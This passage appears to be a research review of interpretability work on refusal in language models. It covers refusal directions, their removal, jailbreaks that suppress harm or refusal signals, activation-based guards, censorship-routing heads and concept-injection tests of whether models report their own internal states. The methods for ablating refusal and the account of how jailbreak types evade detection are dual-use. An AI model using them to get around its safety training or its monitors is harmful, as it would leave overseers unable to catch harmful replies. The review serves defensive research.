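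Most of the strongest connections led to attention values, MLPs or the final output, and few led to attention queries or keys, which determine where heads attend. When the team held all attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering lost only about 9 percent of its performance. The refusal vector therefore seems to work mainly by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead redirect the attention of later heads. However, the refusal experiments trace the effect of an added vector, and the model's own refusal signal could take other routes.

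### Several directions and cones

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether r is the only direction with these effects. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for vectors that met the following conditions:

- Adding more of the vector makes refusal more likely.
- Removing it makes the model answer harmful requests that it had refused.
- Removing it leaves replies to harmless requests almost unchanged.

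They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are vectors at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. (A negative λ could make one vector work against the others.) In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the researchers found cones with up to five dimensions. The cones became less reliable as they grew, since more of the vectors sampled from them had little effect. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

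Vectors at right angles may still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can connect them. Suppose the residual stream contains 4 units of direction b, and a later neuron adds 3 more whenever direction a is present. If a is removed before that neuron, b stays at 4 instead of rising to 7. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the original refusal direction and another at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

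They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Directions a and b meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, a) is the same with b intact as with b removed

cos(x, b) is the same with a intact as with a removed

Here x is the residual stream and cos is cosine similarity. Neither direction can then monitor the other, at least under this intervention and at the last token of the prompt, where the team took its measurements.

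The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately met this criterion, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once prevented more refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction. The researchers concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The paper acknowledges that its search optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Independent directions may also feed into the same later components. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors obtained by three methods and found pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the circuits that carried the vectors' effects overlapped by about 90 percent or more,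 and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect. These vectors had not passed the independence test, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the number of directions is not a reliable guide to the number of mechanisms.

### Refusing for different reasons

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. Directions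 for incomplete questions, for example, produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced warnings about the law or safety.

At the strengths used in the main comparison, adding most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so differences between the directions were hard to see. The differences were clearer when directions were removed. Removing a direction for one kind of refusal usually prevented less than a quarter of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, while removing a single direction estimated from all 11 kinds prevented 70 to 87 percent, depending on the model. The refusals that a "single refusal direction" affects therefore depend on which requests are averaged to estimate it.

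Joad and colleagues explain these results with sparse-autoencoder features. A small core of features is active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number are specific to particular topics or styles. A shared core like this might connect harmful requests with the "can't answer" behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that safety refusals and other ways of declining to answer partly share directions, though it did not study Haiku.

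### Where harmfulness and refusal appear

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two properties that the original direction had combined. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the instruction. The model has access to the full instruction at both positions. They chose these positions because the models refused much less without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

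Most harmful requests are refused and most harmless ones accepted, so the informative cases are the exceptions. The team checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones:

| Request | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
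| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model is about to refuse. Of the nearby positions the team examined, only the last instruction token had activations that grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the later position might represent harmfulness too, but incorrectly in exactly these cases, which would also explain why the model responds wrongly. The groupings can't rule this out, so the team turned to interventions.

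### Pulling the two signals apart

The team computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, again as a difference in means. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions.

The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one calls for a word that resembles a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

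| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as expected if it represents harm. The effect of the refusal direction is ambiguous in the cake example, because "No" could mean either that the model's judgment hasn't changed or that it is refusing. The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction produced "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusal words whatever the question.

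The forced choice makes this result clearer. When a reader asked what would happen without it, the researchers replied that adding the refusal direction can then produce mixed outputs. The model may ignore the question and decline, or it may still give an answer similar to "No".

### A control step between recognition and response

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness and refusal signals can differ without any steering. For some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

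This suggests that a control step connects the recognition of harm to refusal. Harmfulness is readable at an earlier token than refusal, and only attention heads can move information between positions. Some heads might carry the harm signal forward to the template tokens, where other components turn it into a refusal. A jailbreak or fine-tuning could then interrupt this route without removing the recognition of harm. Work in 2026 looked for these heads.

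The steering result supports part of this account because changing the harm signal on the same text changes whether the model refuses, so the signal has a causal effect. To show that the signal works through the refusal direction, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with that direction held fixed. Some of the accepted harmful requests may simply have a harm signal that is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one but too weak to cross the threshold for refusal. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a separate component to intervene.

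In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested what information a model uses to decide whether to refuse. He paired similar requests and swapped parts of their activations, starting with a single harm direction and widening to a "moral subspace", a set of directions that represent moral content more broadly. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, wider swaps changed the model's moral judgments more, but their effect on refusal leveled off at about the level reached by swapping the harm direction alone.

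In the experiment, which used 42 pairs of requests, about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace, so harm recognition is at most part of what drives the decision. A less thorough comparison suggested that other models differ, with Llama 3.1 8B using broader moral content and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B sometimes changing its decision as it reasoned.

OLMo's released training snapshots also suggest that the refusal direction forms late in training. The moral subspace had almost reached its final pretraining form before any safety training. But comparing harmful and harmless requests in a similar way in the pretrained model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the final refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction from the finished model cut refusals from 25 percent to zero and barely affected its moral judgments.

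### Limits on the separation

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but only at some layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Researchers who looked only at the middle layers could therefore conclude that the two directions are the same. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes them as "partially distinct" in longer conversations, where harmfulness was usually easier to detect than refusal.

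Jailbreaks don't always leave recognition intact either. Chua and colleagues examined successful examples of three types, measuring both signals before the model began its reply:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

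Only the persona prompts fit the idea that a model recognizes harm but fails to act on it. The rewritten requests are harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. These results come from reading late-layer activations, not from interventions, but they suggest that natural activity along the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal.

The harmfulness signal returned once the model began a harmful reply, strongly for the persona and rewriting prompts and more weakly for the code prompts. By then, the model's input also included the harmful text it had just written, so the signal may reflect recognition of that text rather than of a plan to write it.

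A harmfulness direction computed as a difference in means can pick up punctuation or wording if the harmful and harmless examples end differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the readings. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' steering results.

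### Using the harmfulness signal as a guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whether its activations at the last instruction token are more like those of harmful or harmless requests. A system could cut off the model's reply when the request is labeled harmful. Latent Guard labeled as harmful 75 percent of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard could also recognize harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

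Such a guard works only if the model still recognizes harm during the attack. The rewritten and code-disguised requests that Chua and colleagues studied might escape a guard that reads only the prompt, though one that also reads activations during the reply might catch some of them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't show whether a model that failed to refuse still recognized the harm. Developers need to repair the link between recognition and refusal if it did, and they need more or better safety data if it didn't.

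Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the link through fine-tuning. Their method, HARC, trains the model to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, before and during the reply. It made jailbreaks succeed less than a quarter as often in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. But HARC also trains the model directly on refusal text, so the improvement alone doesn't show that linking the directions caused it.

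*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model trained to refuse through many directions, several of which could cause refusal by themselves. Removing all ten identified directions raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0 to 1 percent. In a comparison version, whose directions did not work independently, the rate rose to 97 percent. The first model's refusals therefore resemble an OR gate, a structure that tests would miss if they removed only one direction at a time.

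## 2026: the attention heads that link detection to refusal

If a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it, some step between recognition and reply must influence what the model does. Gregory Frank, chief scientist at the company Molt AI, calls this step policy routing, the learned link between what a model detects and how it responds. In 2026 Frank used political censorship to argue that such a step exists, then searched for the attention heads that carry it out. The best-studied candidate has small but measurable effects inside Qwen3-8B, but it is much less clear whether any single head decides if a model refuses.

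### The same topic, different answers

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how nine open models from five developers handle topics that are politically sensitive in China. Probes separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly, yet the models' replies had little in common. Human reviewers classified four models' replies to 32 questions in Chinese, and could put a reply in more than one category:

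| Model | Accurate | Chinese Communist Party framing | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Perfect probe accuracy means little here, because probes that separated food questions from technology questions also scored 100 percent. Frank therefore trained probes on all but one of the political topics and tested them on the topic left out. These probes still classified 87.5 to 100 percent of questions correctly, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general.

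The models might also reply differently because they know different things, but GLM-Z1 is evidence against this as a full explanation. It answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese.

To test whether the detected signal affects replies, Frank removed the direction that separates sensitive questions from ordinary ones. Refusals disappeared in all the models tested, but most had already refused few questions. GLM-4-9B had refused 5 of 48, Phi-4-mini 3 and DeepSeek-R1 2. Across these three, the number of accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B had refused more often, 17 times out of 72, but without the direction it described the wrong event in 39 percent of its replies, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction seems to carry facts about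 the topic as well as a signal to censor it.

Yi-1.5-9B is a clearer example of detection without control. Probes could detect political content in its activations, but the model refused none of the political questions in English and only 6 percent in Chinese. Frank concludes that models learn detection and routing separately, but acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports a similar mismatch for questions with no valid answer. In that study too, steering changed whether models acted on the problem with the question.

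### Four tests for a routing head

Frank then looked for individual heads that turn detection into a response. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used pairs of questions with similar wording, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, and four tests pointed to head 17 in layer 17, or L17.H17:

1. **Attribution screen.** Frank ranked the heads by direct logit attribution toward refusing rather than answering. Heads in the last layers dominate, and L17.H17 comes only 292nd.
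2. **Directional intervention.** Frank removed the political direction from one head's output and measured how much more likely the model then found the text that would follow the ordinary question. L22.H7 had the largest effect, and L17.H17 came sixth.
3. **Activation interchange.** Frank used activation patching between the two questions in a pair, in both directions. Among the ten heads tested, L17.H17 had the strongest combined result.
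4. **Knockout.** Frank set L17.H17's output to zero and measured the direct contributions of six later heads. Five fell, by 5 to 26 percent, and the other rose by 10 percent.

Frank calls L17.H17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers. Because L17.H17 promotes refusal, it would be a gate that blocks an answer when active. The knockout supports the more basic claim that L17.H17 is a controller.

Frank found similar arrangements in two smaller models. Removing the candidate gate reduced the contributions of three of five later heads in each model, by 6 to 16 percent in Phi-4-mini and by 2 to 10 percent in Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, Frank removed ten random heads from similar depths. This reduced the later heads' contributions by 3.9 percent on average and 7.7 percent at most, compared with 10.5 percent for the candidate gate. The candidate gate's influence is therefore greater than general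 disruption would explain, but not by much.

It is less certain that L17.H17 responds to a detection signal from earlier layers. It attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions and to punctuation on the paired questions. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses similar evidence to find what it calls harmful detection heads, whose attention moves to the harmful word when two prompts differ only in that word. It distinguishes these from refusal heads, which write refusal signals while the model generates its reply.

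But attention patterns show only where a head reads from. The head might respond to the word itself rather than to another component's signal that the topic is sensitive. To show that L17.H17 is a monitor, researchers would have to change the detection signal in layers 15 and 16 and check how the head responds.

### How a head can matter while writing little

An earlier version of Frank's paper ranked L17.H17 second by attribution at layer 18, immediately after the head writes to the residual stream. At the output, the head was no longer in the top 20, because later heads had added much more in the same direction.

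An invented example shows how such a head could still matter. Suppose a gate adds 1 unit toward refusal, and five later heads each add 10 units, 2 of which depend on the gate. The total is 51 units, and direct attribution assigns 1 of them, or 2 percent, to the gate. Removing the gate eliminates that unit and 10 units from the later heads, which reduces the total by 22 percent.

In Qwen3-8B, however, the measured effect is far smaller than in this example. Frank gave the model a fixed continuation and measured how unlikely the model found it, first after the sensitive question and then after the ordinary one. The difference between these scores is the gap that the interchange results refer to:

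- **Necessity:** putting L17.H17's activation from the ordinary question into the sensitive run closed 1.13 percent of the gap.
- **Sufficiency:** putting its activation from the sensitive question into the ordinary run reproduced 0.34 percent of the gap.

A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.001, so the result is unlikely to be noise. But the effect is small, since nearly 99 percent of the gap remained after the first swap. L17.H17 is "necessary" only in the sense that the gap shrinks slightly without its usual activation.

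Based on the two percentages, the head has about three times as much effect when the rest of the model is also processing a sensitive question. The four-run formula gives a positive interaction between the head and the rest of the model, about 0.8 percent of the gap. This is consistent with the head needing other components to carry its signal forward.

The earlier version put the direct contribution of the gate and amplifier heads at less than 1 percent of the routing signal at the output, so reducing one of those heads by a quarter barely changes the output directly. If L17.H17 has a large effect on refusal, most of it must pass through other components, such as the heads in layers 30 to 35 that carry much of the final signal. The knockout figures don't include those later heads, because they cover only the amplifiers, which are in layers 22 and 23.

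MLPs are also part of the route. When Frank swapped the outputs of the most important MLP layers between questions, the average effects were 5.2 to 8.7 on a scale where L17.H17 scored about 2. Frank has not yet identified the features involved. The 1,142 heads that the interchange test did not cover may also include stronger gates.

### What happens to the model's replies

These tests measure contributions inside the model or the likelihood of fixed text, so they don't show whether changing a head makes the model stop refusing. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its candidate gate, L13.H7, had a necessity of 3.4 percent and seemed more promising than Qwen's.

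The model responded to harmful requests under six conditions, and two people labeled 33 replies from each condition without knowing which condition each reply came from. The two labelers agreed on 194 of the 198 replies, and a third person settled the other four.

| Heads changed | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| L13.H7 alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
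| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Changing the supposed gate altered one of 33 replies. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so the head could have a modest effect that this sample is too small to detect. Changing ten heads across layers had a large effect. On the 15 requests that appeared in both samples, it turned 11 refusals into other replies and turned no other replies into refusals.

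One explanation is redundancy, where other heads compensate when L13.H7 is removed. A simpler one is that each head adds a little and the total is well above the threshold for refusal. Suppose the score for refusing is 10 units higher than the score for answering, and each of the ten heads adds 1.2 units to that margin. Removing one head leaves a margin of 8.8, so the model still refuses. Removing all ten reduces the margin to −2, so the model answers. In this example the heads act independently, and they look redundant only because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing the heads one after another and measuring the margin after each removal.

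The experiment also lacks a comparison with ten random heads, so some of the large effect may come from general disruption. The group of 26 is a partial check. Changing those heads prevented fewer refusals even though there were more of them, so the choice of heads seems to matter as well as the number. In Gemma 2 2B, changing a band of heads did not clearly reduce refusals.

A more basic difficulty in linking L17.H17 to refusal is that Qwen3-8B refused few of the sensitive questions in the main set. Automated judges found only 9 refusals among the 120 questions (8 on each of 15 topics), and 8 of the 9 were the questions about Tiananmen. Most of the internal evidence from this set therefore comes from questions that the model answered in some form. L17.H17 may influence how the model treats political topics more generally, including how it frames an answer.

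The detection signal itself has a stronger link to refusal. When Frank subtracted increasing amounts of the detection direction on the Tiananmen questions, refusals fell from eight out of eight to none. Adding the direction to the ordinary questions produced refusals on some topics but not others. At the highest strength, the model refused 75 percent of the ordinary questions paired with the Xinjiang questions and none of the ones paired with the Hong Kong questions. Like the earlier work on the refusal direction, this shows that researchers can control refusal by changing a direction, but not that the signal has to pass through L17.H17.

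### From twelve models to three

The April 2026 version of Frank's paper reports the same arrangement of gate and amplifiers in twelve models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The abstract of *How Alignment Routes* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the same claim. The October revision limits the full analysis to three models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. It describes the results for the other nine as screens for candidate heads.

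This is a substantial change, because the screen was almost certain to find a candidate. It selects whichever tested head has the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, and does not require both scores to be positive. The selected heads in the nine models have necessities of 1.0 to 4.7 percent, but without a knockout there is no evidence that later heads depend on them.

In three of the nine models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-72B), the selected head can't be a gate of the kind Frank describes, because it is in the last layer and there are no later heads for it to trigger. It may still affect the output directly or through the MLP in the same layer, but that is a different mechanism. The screen and the directional intervention also selected different heads in seven of the nine models.

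The revision also describes one of the main measurements differently. The earlier version presented a set of figures as the fall in a head's contribution to routing after ablation. The revision describes the same figures as how much more likely the continuation of the ordinary question becomes after the directional intervention, so they do not directly measure refusal.

### Larger models and newer generations

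Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. The directional effect below is for the head with the largest effect in each model, measured in nats per token. A value of x multiplies the typical likelihood of each token by eˣ.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Necessity of selected head | Largest directional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 → 9 | 8.4% → 1.9% | 1.015 → 0.129 |
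| Qwen3, 8 → 32 | 1.1% → 3.2% | 0.137 → 0.105 |
| Phi-4, 3.8 → 14 | 3.4% → 2.6% | 1.422 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 → 72 | 2.4% → 1.3% | 0.906 → 0.016 |

The directional effect was smaller in every larger model. Intervening on one head made each token of the continuation about 2.5 times as likely in Qwen2.5-7B, but intervening on the best single head in the 72-billion-parameter version made each token only 1.6 percent more likely. This fits Frank's suggestion that larger models spread routing over more heads. If they do, tests on single heads will become less useful as models grow.

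The interchange results have no such trend, since necessity fell in three families and rose in Qwen3. The April version's conclusion that interchange was the only reliable way to audit large models now looks too strong, because the head selected in the largest model is in the last layer. The selected heads were also relatively deeper in the larger model of each pair, but Frank did not test whether this holds for other topics or ways of choosing heads.

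The choice of questions can change which head looks like the gate. In Llama 3.2 3B, the candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of question pairs from 16 to 120. Results for Qwen3-8B were more stable. L17.H17 remained the candidate on two further sets of questions, and the same three later heads had the largest directional effects on all three sets, although the heads ranked seventh to twentieth varied. Frank also found that encoding requests greatly reduced the measured effect of the selected heads, so results from ordinary text may not apply to altered text.

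The earlier version of the paper found that, across generations of Qwen models, at most two of the top 20 routing heads had the same layer and head number. A similar mechanism could still have formed in different heads, since there is no reason to expect separately trained models to have the same function in the same numbered head. Either way, a list of important heads from one model is of little use for the next, so an overseer has to start the search again.

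In a small comparison using 24 pairs of questions, refusals rose from 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B to 33 percent in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. Over the same period, an automated judge's score for political slant in the answers rose from 2.62 to the maximum of 5. Someone who monitored only refusals, or activity in the heads that promote them, could have mistaken the newest models for uncensored ones.

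## 2025 to 2026: whether models monitor their own activations

Most tests for internal monitoring change one component and measure another. With a chat model, researchers can also change the internal state and then ask the model whether anything is different. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) introduced the main version of this test, concept injection. Some models sometimes report the change, and two later studies traced parts of the mechanism. It is less clear what triggers these reports. An injection might make a model more inclined to say "yes", or make the conversation seem odd in some general way.

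### Concept injection

The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the residual stream just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average for the same request with other words. The difference is a steering vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing. The prompt is the same in both cases.

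Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, it might write "bread" under the vector's influence, read its own output and conclude that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 control trials, which is compatible with an underlying false-report rate of up to about 3 percent. In some failures, the vector clearly affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

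Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the internal state changed.
- **Internality:** the state affects the report directly, not through text that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents a fact about its state, such as "there is a thought about love", and is not merely pushed to say "love".

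Concept injection can give good evidence for the first three. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is indirect. Adding a bread vector could make a model say "bread" without any monitoring, but saying that it has detected an injected thought seems to require a further step.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use because the model is not told about injections. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but if the researchers had also injected the bread vector before the word appeared, the model tended to accept it as intended. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to write something. A simpler possibility is that the injection made bread seem relevant to the conversation.

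### A general shift toward "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether injecting a concept just makes a model more likely to say "yes". They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, asked whether it detected anything, and compared the scores of "YES" and "NO". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", its accuracy appeared to reach 97.3 percent.

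They then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the logit for "YES" rose relative to "NO" by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore a general shift toward "YES". This shift was too small to change the typical answer, because the logit for "NO" was normally 3.96 higher.

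Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1, and injection did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The objection therefore explains the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Opus 4.1.

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". When Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences they had altered, Llama was right up to 88 percent of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities depended on injecting in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for later layers. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most toward the altered sentence. The researchers suggest that later layers gradually turn this signal into an answer while the disturbance fades, so a late injection leaves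 too few layers to produce the answer. They attribute this to general-purpose attention rather than a special circuit for introspection.

Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used nine sentences and compared the model's answers with those of a probe trained on its activations. They followed OLMo 3 32B through its training:

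| Stage of training | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2 percent of the time even with random weights, before any training. Attention spreads traces of a disturbance to later positions even in an untrained model, and pretraining seems to teach the model to use them. The result also depends heavily on the injection layer. The released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A model that can locate an injection is using information about its internal state, but it may not have comparable access to its reasoning or goals.

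### Evidence carriers and "No" gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the components behind yes-or-no detection. They mainly studied Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection on 38 percent of trials and made no false reports on control trials. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63 others.

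The false-positive rate depends on details of the prompt. The researchers gave each trial a number from 1 to 10 in the prompt. When they used certain higher numbers, the model reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

To find which layers help detect an injection, the researchers replaced each later MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into a normal run. Replacing the output of any one attention layer had little effect.

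They then used transcoders to divide the MLPs' activity into features. Their account has three stages:

1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection of certain concepts gets stronger. Some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms for "granite", and others respond to things like interjections.
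2. The carriers suppress "gate" features in layer 45 and later. In ordinary text, the strongest gate is active just before an emphatic "no".
3. The gates promote the answer "No". When the carriers suppress them, the model is more likely to report an injected thought.

These gates block a report when active. Ablating a gate here means returning it to the value it has without an injection. The injection suppresses the gates, so ablating them turns them back up. Ablating the top 200 gates cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Setting the gates to their suppressed values in runs without an injection produced false reports on up to 25.1 percent of trials. The gates therefore have a large causal effect but do not account for the whole behavior. Ablating the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

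The carriers' influence is much more diffuse. Resetting 441,000 of them to their uninjected values reduced detection from 38.6 to 13.8 percent, while adding their injected values to a normal run produced reports on only about 10.5 percent of trials. Resetting so many features may nearly undo the injection, so this result is weaker evidence for a specific circuit than the result for the gates.

The evidence linking carriers to gates is more direct. Removing all the carriers that suppress the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activity under injection. The gate meets the definition of a monitor because it responds to the carriers while the text stays the same. But its activity has a correlation of only −0.228 with detection, so by itself it only weakly predicts whether the model will report a concept.

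### Is there a single "yes" direction?

Which concepts a model detects seems to depend on more than whether their vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the result, then injecting its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two could trigger a report, but both did for 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts. Similarly, the strongest gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the researchers push in either direction along a concept vector.

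This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the gates may not be specific to questions about injected thoughts, because they are also active before "no" in ordinary text. If injection suppressed them regardless of the question, it would produce the kind of general shift that Hahami and colleagues found. Measuring the gates during unrelated yes-or-no questions would show whether it does.

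### How training produces the default "No"

The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has had no chat training, reports an injection on about 40 percent of injection trials but also on 42.3 percent of control trials. The chat version detects injections at a similar rate but makes no false reports, so the main change is that it says "No" on control trials. The strongest gate's response to injection is also much weaker in the base model. The result resembles the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a default response stays on unless other features inhibit it.

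In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, accurate detection first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO). This method shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to favor the better one. Macar and colleagues then trained an earlier version of OLMo themselves, using 5,000 pairs of replies in different ways:

| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
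|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferred reply chosen at random | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The content of the preference pairs mattered less than the comparison between good and bad replies. Training on only mathematics or only multilingual text also gave a positive score, so the training data does not need to include examples of introspection. The researchers do not know why preference training has this effect.

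Other training seems to hide the ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The starting rate was low because they used a weaker injection than in the main experiments. Removing a random direction did not have this effect in the five models they tested. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which suppresses true reports. Fine-tuning several models to affirm such states also increased detection while keeping false positives near zero.

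Training a single vector and adding it to Gemma's activations on every trial produced an even larger improvement. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, still with no false positives. A model may therefore carry a usable signal even when its output is that it detected nothing.

For an overseer, the false positives could matter more than the detection rate. If someone tampered with 100 of 100,000 conversations, then at the rates measured after the refusal direction was removed, the model would report about 64 of the altered conversations and about 7,300 of the unaltered ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 reports would be correct.

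### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model can detect an injected concept and locate it. Each prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model answers with a label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so they need no judge to interpret free-form replies, and the model cannot draw on anything it has already written.

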